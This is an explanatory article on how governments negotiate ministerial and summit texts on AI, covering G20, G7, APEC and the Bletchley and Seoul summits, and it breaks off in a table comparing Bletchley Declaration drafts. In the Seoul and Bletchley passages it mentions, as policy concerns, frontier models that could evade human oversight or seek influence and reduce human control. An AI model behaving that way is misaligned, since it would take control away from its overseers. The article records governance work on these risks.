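# Ministerial meetings on AI safety, sustainability and resilience: how governments conduct them and what becomes of their texts

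## What a ministerial meeting is and how its text is made

At a ministerial meeting on artificial intelligence (AI), ministers rather than presidents or prime ministers represent their countries in international talks on AI policy. The meeting usually ends with a written text, most of which officials have negotiated beforehand. Some ministerial meetings are part of the yearly meetings of a standing forum such as the G20, a group of large economies. Others have taken place at the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At the Seoul summit, on 22 May 2024, ministers held one session on AI safety and another on sustainability and resilience.

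Safety mostly means preventing severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers named models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. Sustainability mainly concerns the energy and materials that AI uses, but it also has a looser social sense. The hosts' official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), treated resilience against AI's worst effects as a condition for its sustainable advance. Resilience here meant society's ability to withstand such things as disinformation and upheaval in the labour market. Lee Jong-ho, the Korean minister who co-chaired, used the word in the same way in his welcoming remarks, which appear in Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of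 Science and ICT*. By February 2026 the word described AI systems and infrastructure instead. The New Delhi draft that EU governments received, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), mentioned it alongside energy efficiency. "Resilience" can therefore have nearly unrelated meanings in different texts that governments endorse.

### Officials, ministers and leaders

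Governments do this kind of work at three levels, and officials do most of it. According to *The G20*, an explainer from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), the G20 involves over 100 meetings of technical officials and policymakers in two tracks, one led by finance ministers and central bank governors and the other by sherpas. A sherpa is the senior official who negotiates a summit text for a government before the meeting; the G20 describes its sherpas as "personal emissaries of the Leaders". The sherpa track has 15 working groups, including one on the digital economy. The chair of each group reports to the ministers responsible, but their deputies review the report first, so at least two layers of officials have worked on a text before a minister sees it.

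Ministers settle what their officials could not and give the result political approval. Leaders meet more briefly and cover a wider agenda, but they have authority over every ministry. This matters for AI because a science minister can fund a laboratory that tests models, but electricity supply and the retraining of workers normally belong to ministers who are not at the meeting. Pledges on sustainability and resilience are therefore often harder for the ministers present to carry out.

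Governments assign AI to different ministries, so the ministers who attend hold different portfolios. Lee's ministry covered science and information technology. Michelle Donelan, the British co-chair in Seoul, was secretary of state for science, innovation and technology. In New Delhi, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke to the press about the declaration. Australia's industry department publishes the Seoul texts. Foreign ministries also take part as hosts and negotiators. South Korea's gave the welcome reception in Seoul and ran a separate AI forum at the same site. People from companies, universities and civil society also took part in the Seoul session, but only governments and the EU put their names to the ministers' text.

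### From the concept note to the press conference

The host begins with a concept note, a short paper setting out the meeting's purpose and the questions ministers should take up. The G20's working groups start from issues notes, in which the presidency combines unfinished business from earlier years with topics it wants to add. Brazil, the 2024 host, listed its concept notes online beside the leaders' declaration, on the site for the G20's *Sherpa Track*. The host has the most influence at this stage, because a question missing from the note is unlikely to reach the text.

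The host then decides whom to invite, and can invite different countries to sessions at different levels. For the Seoul summit, South Korea and the United Kingdom invited China only to the ministerial session, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, which Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The host then circulates a draft. In each capital, the lead ministry typically shows it to other ministries, and lawyers look for phrases that sound like a treaty. The European Union's *Reply to the questionnaire on the practice of States and international organisations* (2024) describes the EU's own procedure. Several services of the European Commission examine the draft. The Council of the European Union, where the member states sit, must endorse it before the Commission can do so on the Union's behalf, and the European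 Parliament has no part. For the New Delhi summit, the Council sent a revised draft to its telecommunications working party about a week beforehand, and three days later delegations had a version with blanks for the number and names of the endorsing countries. Taking part in the drafting does not oblige anyone to endorse the text. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of proceedings of the JHA Counsellors* covers a human rights negotiation at the Council of Europe in which the Commission offered input on a political declaration and put off deciding whether the EU should endorse it.

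Officials in the capitals send back their comments as changes to the draft. The UN's training institute, UNITAR, collected the UN's rules for this in *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020). A delegation that updates an old resolution must start from the adopted text and mark every change. The AI summits have no such rulebook, though drafters everywhere like wording that governments have already accepted, because nobody has to clear it again. Sherpas, or officials who stand in for them, settle the remaining disagreements in a series of calls. By custom, disputed words stay in square brackets until one side gives way or somebody finds a vaguer phrase that both accept.

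By the day of the meeting, most of the text is usually settled. The host minister makes opening remarks, and the other ministers follow with prepared statements, normally a few minutes each. Some meetings then continue without press or outside guests, so that ministers can respond to one another instead of reading. Outsiders can't easily judge how much real exchange takes place. The hosts of the *AI Seoul Summit*, for example, published the themes of the two sessions and the names of the co-chairs, but not the speaking times or whether any part was private.

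The text can become final by adoption or by endorsement. In adoption, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text agreed. In endorsement, each government tells the host whether to list its name, and names can be added after the ministers have left. In New Delhi, the declaration was still unpublished a day after journalists expected it, while Vaishnaw hoped for more signatories, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026).

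The meeting ends with a press conference. Lee and Donelan held the one in Seoul together, according to Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. The headline put low-power chips first, although the ministers' statement opened with six paragraphs on safety.

### The documents and whom they bind

An outcome document is any text that a meeting issues. A declaration is the most formal kind and usually comes from leaders; a ministerial statement is the equivalent from ministers. A statement of intent announces a plan by a group of governments, often a small one, to cooperate on something specific. A chair's statement is the host's own account of the meeting. SAIIA's *G20 Documents* describes the G20's version as "a concise overview of the discussions", which the host country or the chairperson prepares. Other participants need not endorse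 it, so at most it binds the host. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three outcome documents from the Seoul summit. Leaders agreed to a declaration and an annex, which was a statement of intent, and ministers agreed to a statement of their own.

None of these creates a legal duty. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the development of international law, is now working out how to describe agreements of this kind. Its drafting committee has provisionally defined one as a written agreement between states, or involving international organisations, that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law (Fife, 2026, *Non-legally binding international agreements*). The committee chose the words "as such" carefully, because a non-binding text may still help to show how states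 understand a treaty and can have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

In the European Union's view, a document's legal status depends on the parties' intention rather than its title. A court would infer that intention from the terms and the circumstances. The EU therefore tries to avoid or limit numbered articles, references to "the Parties", and the verbs "shall", "agree", "undertake" and "commit" in non-binding texts. Summit drafters are less strict. The ministers' text from the AI Seoul Summit uses "we are committed" four times, and the EU still endorsed it. The obligation is political, so a government that ignores it risks embarrassment, awkward questions at home and less trust at the next negotiation, but not a court case.

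### The ladder of verbs

Such a text creates no legal duty, so its force depends largely on its verbs. Researchers at the University of Toronto track whether members of the G7, G20 and BRICS keep their promises. Their rules for deciding which verbs amount to a promise are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). The table applies those rules to versions of one invented sentence, from the weakest wording to the strongest.

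| Invented sentence | What the ministers have done | Commitment, by the rules of the Global Governance Program? |
|---|---|---|
| We take note of proposals to test AI models before release. | Shown that they have seen the proposals | No |
| We recognize the importance of testing AI models before release. | Accepted that testing matters | No |
| We welcome efforts to test AI models before release. | Approved of what somebody is doing | No |
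| We encourage the testing of AI models before release. | Expressed a hope that somebody will act | Sometimes, depending on who has to act |
| We intend to test AI models before release. | Announced a plan of their own | Yes |
| We commit to testing AI models before release. | Given their word | Yes |

The weakest verbs in these texts, "takes note of" and "notes", have an official definition. In September 2001 the UN General Assembly adopted a draft decision from its president, *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), under which both terms are neutral and express "neither approval nor disapproval". For the other verbs, the best source is *Guide to climate negotiations terminology*, by Duvic-Paoli, Madariaga and colleagues (2024). It defines recognizing as admitting that something is true and welcoming as receiving it positively. Encouraging somebody, it explains, in practice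 means hoping that they will act. The verbs in the middle have only a loose order of strength, since negotiators tend to recognize facts and welcome actions.

Added words can strengthen or weaken a verb. "Note with appreciation" expresses approval, and "note with concern" implies that a response should follow. Duvic-Paoli and colleagues single out "as appropriate" as a phrase that weakens a duty. The Seoul ministers used it when they wrote that their institutes planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets, which leaves each government free to decide how much to share.

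The Toronto researchers count a sentence as a commitment only if, in addition to having a strong verb, it is precise, looks to the future and binds the members themselves or an institution they control. "We commit to testing AI models" might not be precise enough, because it doesn't specify which models, who tests them or by when. The researchers also distinguish promises to do more than before from promises to do no more than before, which use wording such as "remain committed", "continue" or "support", and they class the second kind as low in ambition.

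There is some evidence that the difference is reflected in what governments do. Of the pledges from the G7's 1996 summit that the Global Governance Program assessed, 12 with high ambition averaged 78% compliance and nine with low ambition averaged 60%. For the 2025 summit, the figures were 78% and 70% before the researchers halved the second to 35% as a penalty for low ambition. A gap of eight points across 20 pledges is weak evidence, and the causation could run the other way, with governments reserving their firmest verbs for things they already intend to do.

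### Consensus and the ways round it

In diplomacy, consensus usually means that no participant objects strongly enough to stop the text. There is no vote, so each government in effect has a veto over every sentence, and the wording moves toward what the most reluctant government will accept. A weaker verb is often the easiest concession. For example, a sentence that only "takes note" of testing keeps the subject in the document, and governments on both sides can cite it in their favour. Negotiators can also move disagreements into the preamble, the introductory part of the text, which Duvic-Paoli and colleagues describe as a place where even conflicting ideas can appear together because it creates no obligations on its own.

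Endorsement should weaken this effect, since a government that dislikes a text can stay off the list without blocking anyone else. But a host that wants a long list faces much the same pressure. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts references to "AI safety" in the main declaration of each AI summit. There are 15 in the Bletchley Park declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed, and none in the New Delhi declaration, which 92 countries, the EU and a UN agency endorsed. Critics found the New Delhi text too generic to protect the public, Dawn reported in *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). The number of endorsers cannot fully explain the difference, because each host also chose new themes. The Seoul ministers' statement, which the count omits, has detailed passages on severe risks and carries the names of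 27 countries and the EU.

A host who cannot get agreement can issue a chair's statement. This takes little effort and commits nobody else, but it can make a later joint text easier to agree. At Bletchley Park the chair issued a statement on safety testing. Six months later, ten countries and the EU acknowledged that statement in the opening lines of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

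Another way is to let a smaller group go ahead. Those eleven signatories could agree on scientific cooperation without waiting for every government at the next day's ministerial session. They also put the detail in an annex, which let the leaders keep their main declaration general. The hosts in New Delhi did something similar with separate voluntary texts. The full list of endorsers only took note of a charter on access to AI resources, while 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself, by the count of Singh and colleagues.

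## How ministers' texts reach leaders in the G20, G7 and APEC, 2019 to 2026

In standing forums, ministers routinely meet a few weeks before the leaders' summit and agree a statement. Leaders then "welcome" or "endorse" it in their own declaration and often reuse some of its sentences, since governments have already accepted the wording. Leaders can also assign work to ministers and have them report back.

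Three forums have dealt with AI at the level of both ministers and leaders. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies, and the EU takes part. The G20 includes those seven and large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 members around the Pacific, including the United States and China.

### From the OECD to Osaka, 2019

The G20's principles began in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that does economic research and sets policy standards. The background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe how its members wrote them. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee decided to set up an expert group. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.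 The committee turned their work into a draft, approved it in mid-March and sent it to the OECD's Council, where ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. According to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, 42 countries signed, including six from outside the OECD. The signatories included the United States but not China.

The first part of the Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values, transparency, safety, and accountability. Under the safety principle, AI systems should work properly throughout their lifecycle and not "pose unreasonable safety risk", even under foreseeable misuse. The second part contains five recommendations to governments, on research, digital infrastructure, policy, workers and international cooperation. An OECD recommendation has no legal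 force, but members expect one another to do their utmost to carry it out, and members that don't intend to do so usually abstain.

G20 trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD's vote. In the *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), they wrote that they were "committed to a human-centered approach to AI", guided by principles in an annex. The annex reproduces all five OECD principles and all five recommendations almost word for word, with American spelling. The G20 "supports" the principles, which apply to everyone who builds or runs AI, but only "takes note of" the recommendations, which cover what the ministers' own governments should do. In UN usage, "takes note of" is a neutral phrase.

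They also left out most of what made the OECD's text work as a standard:

- **Definitions.** The OECD defined an AI system, its lifecycle and the "AI actors" who develop or use it. The G20 annex uses these terms without defining them. When the OECD revised its Recommendation in November 2023 to bring the definition of an AI system up to date, the G20's version had no definition to revise.
- **Instructions.** The OECD recommended that governments "promote and implement" the principles and called on AI actors to do the same. The annex has neither instruction.
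- **Monitoring.** The OECD told its digital policy committee to write practical guidance and to report on implementation within five years. The G20 ministers said they would share information, partly through an existing collection of digital policies.

The most likely reason is that the G20 includes China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which had not joined the OECD's Recommendation. It would have been hard to persuade them to let an OECD committee monitor them. The principles were vague enough for all of them to accept. Trade was harder to agree on, and the hosts put some of the ministers' views on it into a separate chairs' statement, which Ibaraki Prefecture (2020) reprinted in its record of the meeting. According to the chairs, many ministers had "expressed serious concerns" about trade tensions.

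The leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. In the *G20 Osaka Leaders' Declaration* (2019), they "welcome" the Tsukuba statement in a paragraph on trade and "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles" in a later one on innovation. Much of the declaration's wording about AI comes from the ministers. Both groups called responsible AI "a driving force" for the UN's development goals, but the leaders cut the end of the ministers' sentence, which was about reducing risks to society's values. They also cut the ministers' list of problems that AI might cause, including job losses, threats to privacy and new digital divides.

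The leaders didn't attach or list the principles either, so their declaration doesn't show that the G20 had a principle on AI safety. The ITUC, an international confederation of trade unions, pointed out this lack of specifics in its assessment of the summit but still considered the principles an important outcome. Neither the ministers nor the leaders addressed AI's electricity use. The principles mention protecting the natural environment, but only as something AI should help achieve. The digital part of the Tsukuba statement mentions resilience only as a quality of smart cities.

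In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, G20 digital ministers went further and declared their support for both parts of the principles, including the recommendations they had only noted in 2019, as Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies* shows. They also said that they would "each commit to advance" the principles, "in accordance with national priorities". "Commit" is firmer than "note", but the qualifier leaves each country wide discretion. Ministers can evidently accept a weak verb as a temporary compromise and revisit it once the text has become familiar.

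### The Hiroshima process, 2023

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT had made generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, an urgent subject for governments. The G7's digital ministers met at Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. A draft of their joint statement had circulated for some time, and The Yomiuri Shimbun's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023) described it nine days before the meeting. ChatGPT still dominated the talks. According to an account carried by Asia News Network (2023), all the ministers spoke about AI, and a participant called the discussions "very intense".

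In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers asked their leaders to "take note of our discussions". The leaders went further in their Hiroshima communiqué of 20 May 2023, turning some of the ministers' intentions into assignments. They kept other passages unchanged and left some out.

| Subject | Ministers at Takasaki, 30 April | Leaders at Hiroshima, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing generative AI's opportunities and challenges | A need to take stock "in the near term" | A need to "immediately take stock" |
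| Further talks | "We plan to convene future G7 discussions on generative AI" | "We task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process", for discussions by the end of the year |
| Action plan on making tools for trustworthy AI work across borders | "Endorse" | "Welcome" |
| Technical standards | Through "private sector-led multistakeholder processes" | Through "multi-stakeholder processes" |
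| Secure routes for submarine cables, to make networks more resilient | "We are committed to deepen our cooperation" | The same sentence, word for word |
| Energy efficiency of data centres | On a list of continuing work | Absent from the section on digital policy |

Ministers had largely written the leaders' order to set up the Hiroshima process. All five topics that the leaders suggested (governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use) were already on the Takasaki list. The leaders added a name, a working group, a deadline and their authority over other ministries.

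The ministers reported back on 7 September, after a virtual meeting. In the *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement* of September 2023, they endorsed four items "to be presented to G7 Leaders": an OECD report on generative AI, work on guiding principles, a code of conduct for developers, and joint projects. The statement included ten possible principles for advanced AI. Developers would, among other things, take safety measures before releasing a system, look for vulnerabilities afterwards, publish its capabilities and limits, and protect it against cyberattacks and disloyal insiders.

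On 30 October the leaders issued a separate statement on AI, the *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). In it they "welcome" the finished principles and code, and "call on" organisations developing advanced AI to commit to the code. They could not easily have used a stronger verb, because the code is voluntary and the organisations were not party to the talks. In a further mandate, the leaders "instruct relevant ministers to accelerate" work on a broader policy framework and finish it by the end of the year, and they ask for a work plan.

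Between September and October, drafters added a principle on personal data and intellectual property, bringing the total to 11, and extended another to cover incident reporting. They also changed the research priorities from "societal, environmental and safety risks" to "societal, safety and security risks". The environment appears in the final list only where developers are to use AI against the climate crisis. They are not asked to limit the energy that their systems use.

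The ministers completed the framework on 1 December 2023. In that month's *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers' Statement*, they said they "endorse" it and encouraged everyone involved with AI to follow the principles "as relevant, as appropriate". They added a twelfth principle, on responsible use, and planned a public list of organisations that had committed to the code. With the OECD's help, they would propose ways to monitor whether those organisations kept to it. This went further than the G20's version of the OECD principles, which had no monitoring arrangement.

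Five days later, in the *G7 Leaders' Statement* of December 2023, the leaders "endorse the outcomes" of that ministerial meeting and name both the framework and the work plan. They repeat the ministers' praise for their own work, calling the framework "the first successful international framework" of its kind. They also change the ministers' phrase "democracies can act quickly" to "we can act quickly".

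The exchange took just over seven months, which is fast for an international text. It helped that Japan held the presidency throughout, that the September and December meetings were virtual, that the G7 is small, and that no government had to change a law. Ministers and leaders repeatedly said that approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members". This let the EU continue with its AI legislation while other members relied on voluntary measures. Hiroshima is therefore good evidence that leaders' backing can speed up ministers' work, but weaker evidence that it can settle disagreements between governments.

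### APEC's year of AI, 2025

South Korea chaired APEC in 2025. Digital and AI ministers met in Incheon on 4 August and issued a joint statement on innovation, digital connectivity and a safe environment for AI. Leaders met in Gyeongju on 31 October and 1 November and issued an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, separate from their main declaration. The initiative covers AI-led growth, wider access to AI skills and benefits, and investment in resilient AI infrastructure. Ministers at Takasaki also used resilience to describe infrastructure.

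Because the United States and China both belong to APEC, the initiative has political weight that a G7 text lacks. But it is general, and it gives developers nothing comparable to the Hiroshima code. The timing fits the usual route from ministers to leaders, since the same host held the ministers' meeting in August and the leaders' meeting less than three months later. However, timing and shared themes are weaker evidence that ministers influenced the leaders' text than the sentences copied at Osaka and Hiroshima.

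The G7's calendar was less orderly in these years. Its digital ministers met in March and October 2024, before and after the leaders' summit in June, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings*. In 2025 they didn't meet until December, half a year after the summit in Kananaskis, Canada. A text issued that late cannot shape the same year's summit, though it can carry out what leaders have already decided or be taken up under the next presidency.

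That late text was the *G7 2025 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration*, which ministers agreed in Montréal with South Korea as a guest. According to the UK government's summary of the Montréal documents, its main subjects were AI for growth, quantum technologies, a "resilient and competitive digital economy" and supply chain security. The ministers also issued a statement on helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. Safety was not among the headings. Headings are only a rough guide to a text's content, but the emphasis on growth is a clear change from 2023, when the ministers called managing the risks of advanced AI urgent.

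### From Paris to Evian, 2026

Under France's G7 presidency in 2026, ministers again met before leaders. Digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, and leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June. The leaders' text came 19 days after the ministers' text, compared with 20 days between Tsukuba and Osaka and 20 between Takasaki and Hiroshima.

AI safety was again a listed subject in the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026), along with AI adoption, digital resilience and efficiency, and children's online safety, according to the UK government's page for the declaration. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reports that the ministers acknowledged that AI systems "can be misused for malicious purposes". They also called for secure AI systems and better ways of detecting AI-generated content, according to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach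 to protecting children online*. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety* reports that the declaration promotes what ministers called "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" and wider use of AI by small businesses. This idea of safety emphasises misuse and vulnerabilities, and is narrower than the one in Seoul in 2024, where ministers also mentioned models that could evade human oversight.

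Energy was the hardest subject. After months of talks, the ministers "only nodded to AI's energy impact", according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Agence Europe attributed the weak wording on data centres to American reservations. The ministers agreed to keep working on a digital and AI sector that is "resilient and resource-efficient", in the UK government's description. They recognised that AI was putting growing pressure on energy and infrastructure, and added that it could also make energy systems more efficient. The agreed text did little more than describe the problem, although AI's demand for electricity was much larger than it had been three years earlier, when the G7 at Takasaki listed the energy efficiency of data centres as something to improve.

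The leaders' discussion at Evian took a different direction from the ministers', partly because of an order the US government issued after the ministers had met. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice. This gave the other G7 governments a concrete reason to worry about relying on American models, and access to those models became a main topic of the summit.

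Leaders discussed it on the last day with the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended (Arab News, *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*, 2026). According to Bitter, executives came from every G7 country and from India. Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026) describes this as only the second formal summit session G7 leaders had held with business representatives, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. The discussion covered a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

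There is little sign that any of this drew on the Paris declaration. The leaders' main request on frontier AI is in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which doesn't mention the digital ministers or their text. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, including its effects on finance, productivity and jobs. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information and identify good practices "as appropriate", and encouraged more contact between cybersecurity agencies.

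The omission is significant because the same statement credits ministers on another subject. The leaders noted that finance ministers and central bank governors had begun work on global economic imbalances since the previous summit, and based several paragraphs on that work. They promised to continue it in the G20, which the United States chairs in 2026, but gave the G20 no task on AI.

The leaders' growth statement also covers energy and resilience, but not in relation to AI. The energy passages are about shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, supply chains and oil reserves, and the resilience passages are about economies, supply chains and the financial system. The leaders did not connect AI with electricity demand, even though their digital ministers had spent months arguing about the connection.

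Besides the growth statement, the leaders at Evian reached an agreement, quoted by Bitter, on sharing data and on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The agreement resembles the safety testing that ministers have discussed elsewhere, and officials who worked on the Paris text may well have contributed to it. But Bitter traces the summit's AI work to the session with executives and the dispute over American models, and doesn't mention the digital ministers.

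Evian followed the Hiroshima pattern in part, as leaders again gave ministers and officials new work, but they gave it to different ministers. Finance ministers and central bankers are better placed to judge how AI might affect banks or wages, and cyber experts know more about attacks on computer systems. The growth statement gave no part in the next stage to the digital ministers, who had negotiated the G7's most detailed AI text of the year.

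## Bletchley Park, November 2023: the first AI safety summit

The United Kingdom opened the first international summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023, two days after G7 leaders published the Hiroshima code of conduct. It took place at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Unlike the G7 and G20, the summit had no fixed membership, so the British hosts could choose the subject and the guests.

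### A small meeting on frontier AI

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced the summit in June, on the day he met President Biden at the White House. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, said the aim was to agree measures to evaluate and monitor "the most significant risks from AI". By the autumn the organisers had narrowed this to two kinds of risk from frontier AI. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described them as misuse, such as a model helping somebody carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems.

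The organisers argued that these risks were urgent because models were improving fast and even their developers found new capabilities hard to predict. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to forums that already dealt with them, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima process. A week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak added that only the companies that built the models were testing them, and that governments should not let them mark "their own homework". But he didn't want to legislate quickly, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His main goal for the summit was therefore a joint statement about the nature of the risks.

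Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was one of two officials who prepared the summit for Sunak. Clifford wrote that there would be about 100 guests, divided roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. Many startups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford said that the only companies admitted would be those "building the most powerful models", so that the other guests could scrutinise them, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

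The organisers did not apply that rule strictly. The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and related organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies and seven multilateral organisations. Sony, the security firm Darktrace and the trade association techUK were on it. Half of the 40 industry guests were headquartered in the United States, as UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported. About 150 people took part.

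Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and several trade union confederations, called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their objections to a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculative risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted governments to discuss harms people were already suffering, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and discredited methods of predictive policing.

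The organisers had already answered part of this. They said they did not mean to play down wider harms, and that a useful discussion had to be small. For everyone else, they held online question sessions and four preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK. Civil society groups were also on the guest list, including the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. But the list included no trade union, and none of the four partners represented workers. The work of other forums is a fair reason for a narrow agenda, but it doesn't explain why the people most exposed to automation had so little part in the discussion.

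### The invitation to China

The British government first described the summit as one for "like-minded countries", according to the Financial Times, but invited China in September. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that it "would not be safe" if China had one method of ensuring safety and the rest of the world had another.

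The strongest opposition came from Sunak's own party. Former prime minister Liz Truss asked him to withdraw the invitation to China because, she said, Beijing treated AI as a means of state control and "no reasonable person" expected it to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, also quote Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, who thought that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". The Conservative MP Bob Seely, another critic of Beijing, saw a risk that China would learn what others were doing and then go its own way, but thought it wrong to exclude the country before the conversation had begun.

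The government compromised by inviting China to part of the summit. Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would attend the first day but not the second. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions in which like-minded countries worked together, according to Fortune (2023). CSIS describes the arrangement slightly differently, saying that the hosts invited China only to the ministerial meeting and did the same in Seoul.

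China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. Wu said Beijing was ready to collaborate more on an international "governance framework", according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). China also endorsed the declaration. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said this proved wrong both those who wanted to exclude China and those who had thought an agreement with it impossible. It did prove the second group wrong. But Truss's objection was that China would not keep its word, and the declaration requires so little of governments that endorsing it could not show whether China would.

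### Eight roundtables and a smaller group

Donelan opened the first day, and the guests split into eight roundtables, four on risks and four on how to address them. Ministers chaired only three. Each chair reported back, and the UK government published the results that day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

| Subject | Chair | A main point from the chair's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Models like GPT-4 make attacks slightly easier for unskilled people, and later models will very likely be more capable |
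| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its open release |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but there is too little evidence to rule it out for future ones |
| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | AI already threatens democracy and human rights, and governments should make better use of existing rules |
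| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British minister | Companies must improve their safety policies within months, and governments still need to regulate |
| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation can encourage innovation |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate safety research and testing over the next year |
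| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British chief scientific adviser | Scientists should design safety tests, but sellers of AI should have to prove their products safe |

Some of these discussions went well beyond what governments were ready to endorse. Teo's group thought that restrictions on some frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be suitable. The summaries don't attribute views to individuals, so the idea may have come from a scientist, a company or a government. Donelan's group said the world might need more "societal resilience" once capable AI was common, which is close to what resilience meant in Seoul six months later. Environmental sustainability hardly came up.

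On the second day Sunak met a smaller group. *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (The National, 2023) listed the expected participants as representatives of the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. Not all were heads of government; Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States. The group first discussed international priorities for the next five years, and company executives joined them for a second session.

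Donelan and other ministers met in parallel. The host's summaries of their talks, a second set under the title *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), mostly cover follow-up work and the benefits of AI. Some ministers worried about deepfakes because many countries would hold elections within a year. The most concrete subject at Bletchley, testing models before release, therefore went to leaders and companies rather than to the ministers whose departments would have to organise the tests.

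### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments agreed the declaration on the first day, but officials had written nearly all of it by then. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) described a draft dated 16 October in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm*. The British were already close to a final version, and officials aimed to finish the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit. The roundtables are unlikely to have changed anything in it.

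The British wanted the text to mention "catastrophic" harm, and both the draft and the final version do. Negotiators softened much of the surrounding language.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|
| AI "must be designed" to be safe | AI "should be designed" to be safe |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
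| Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
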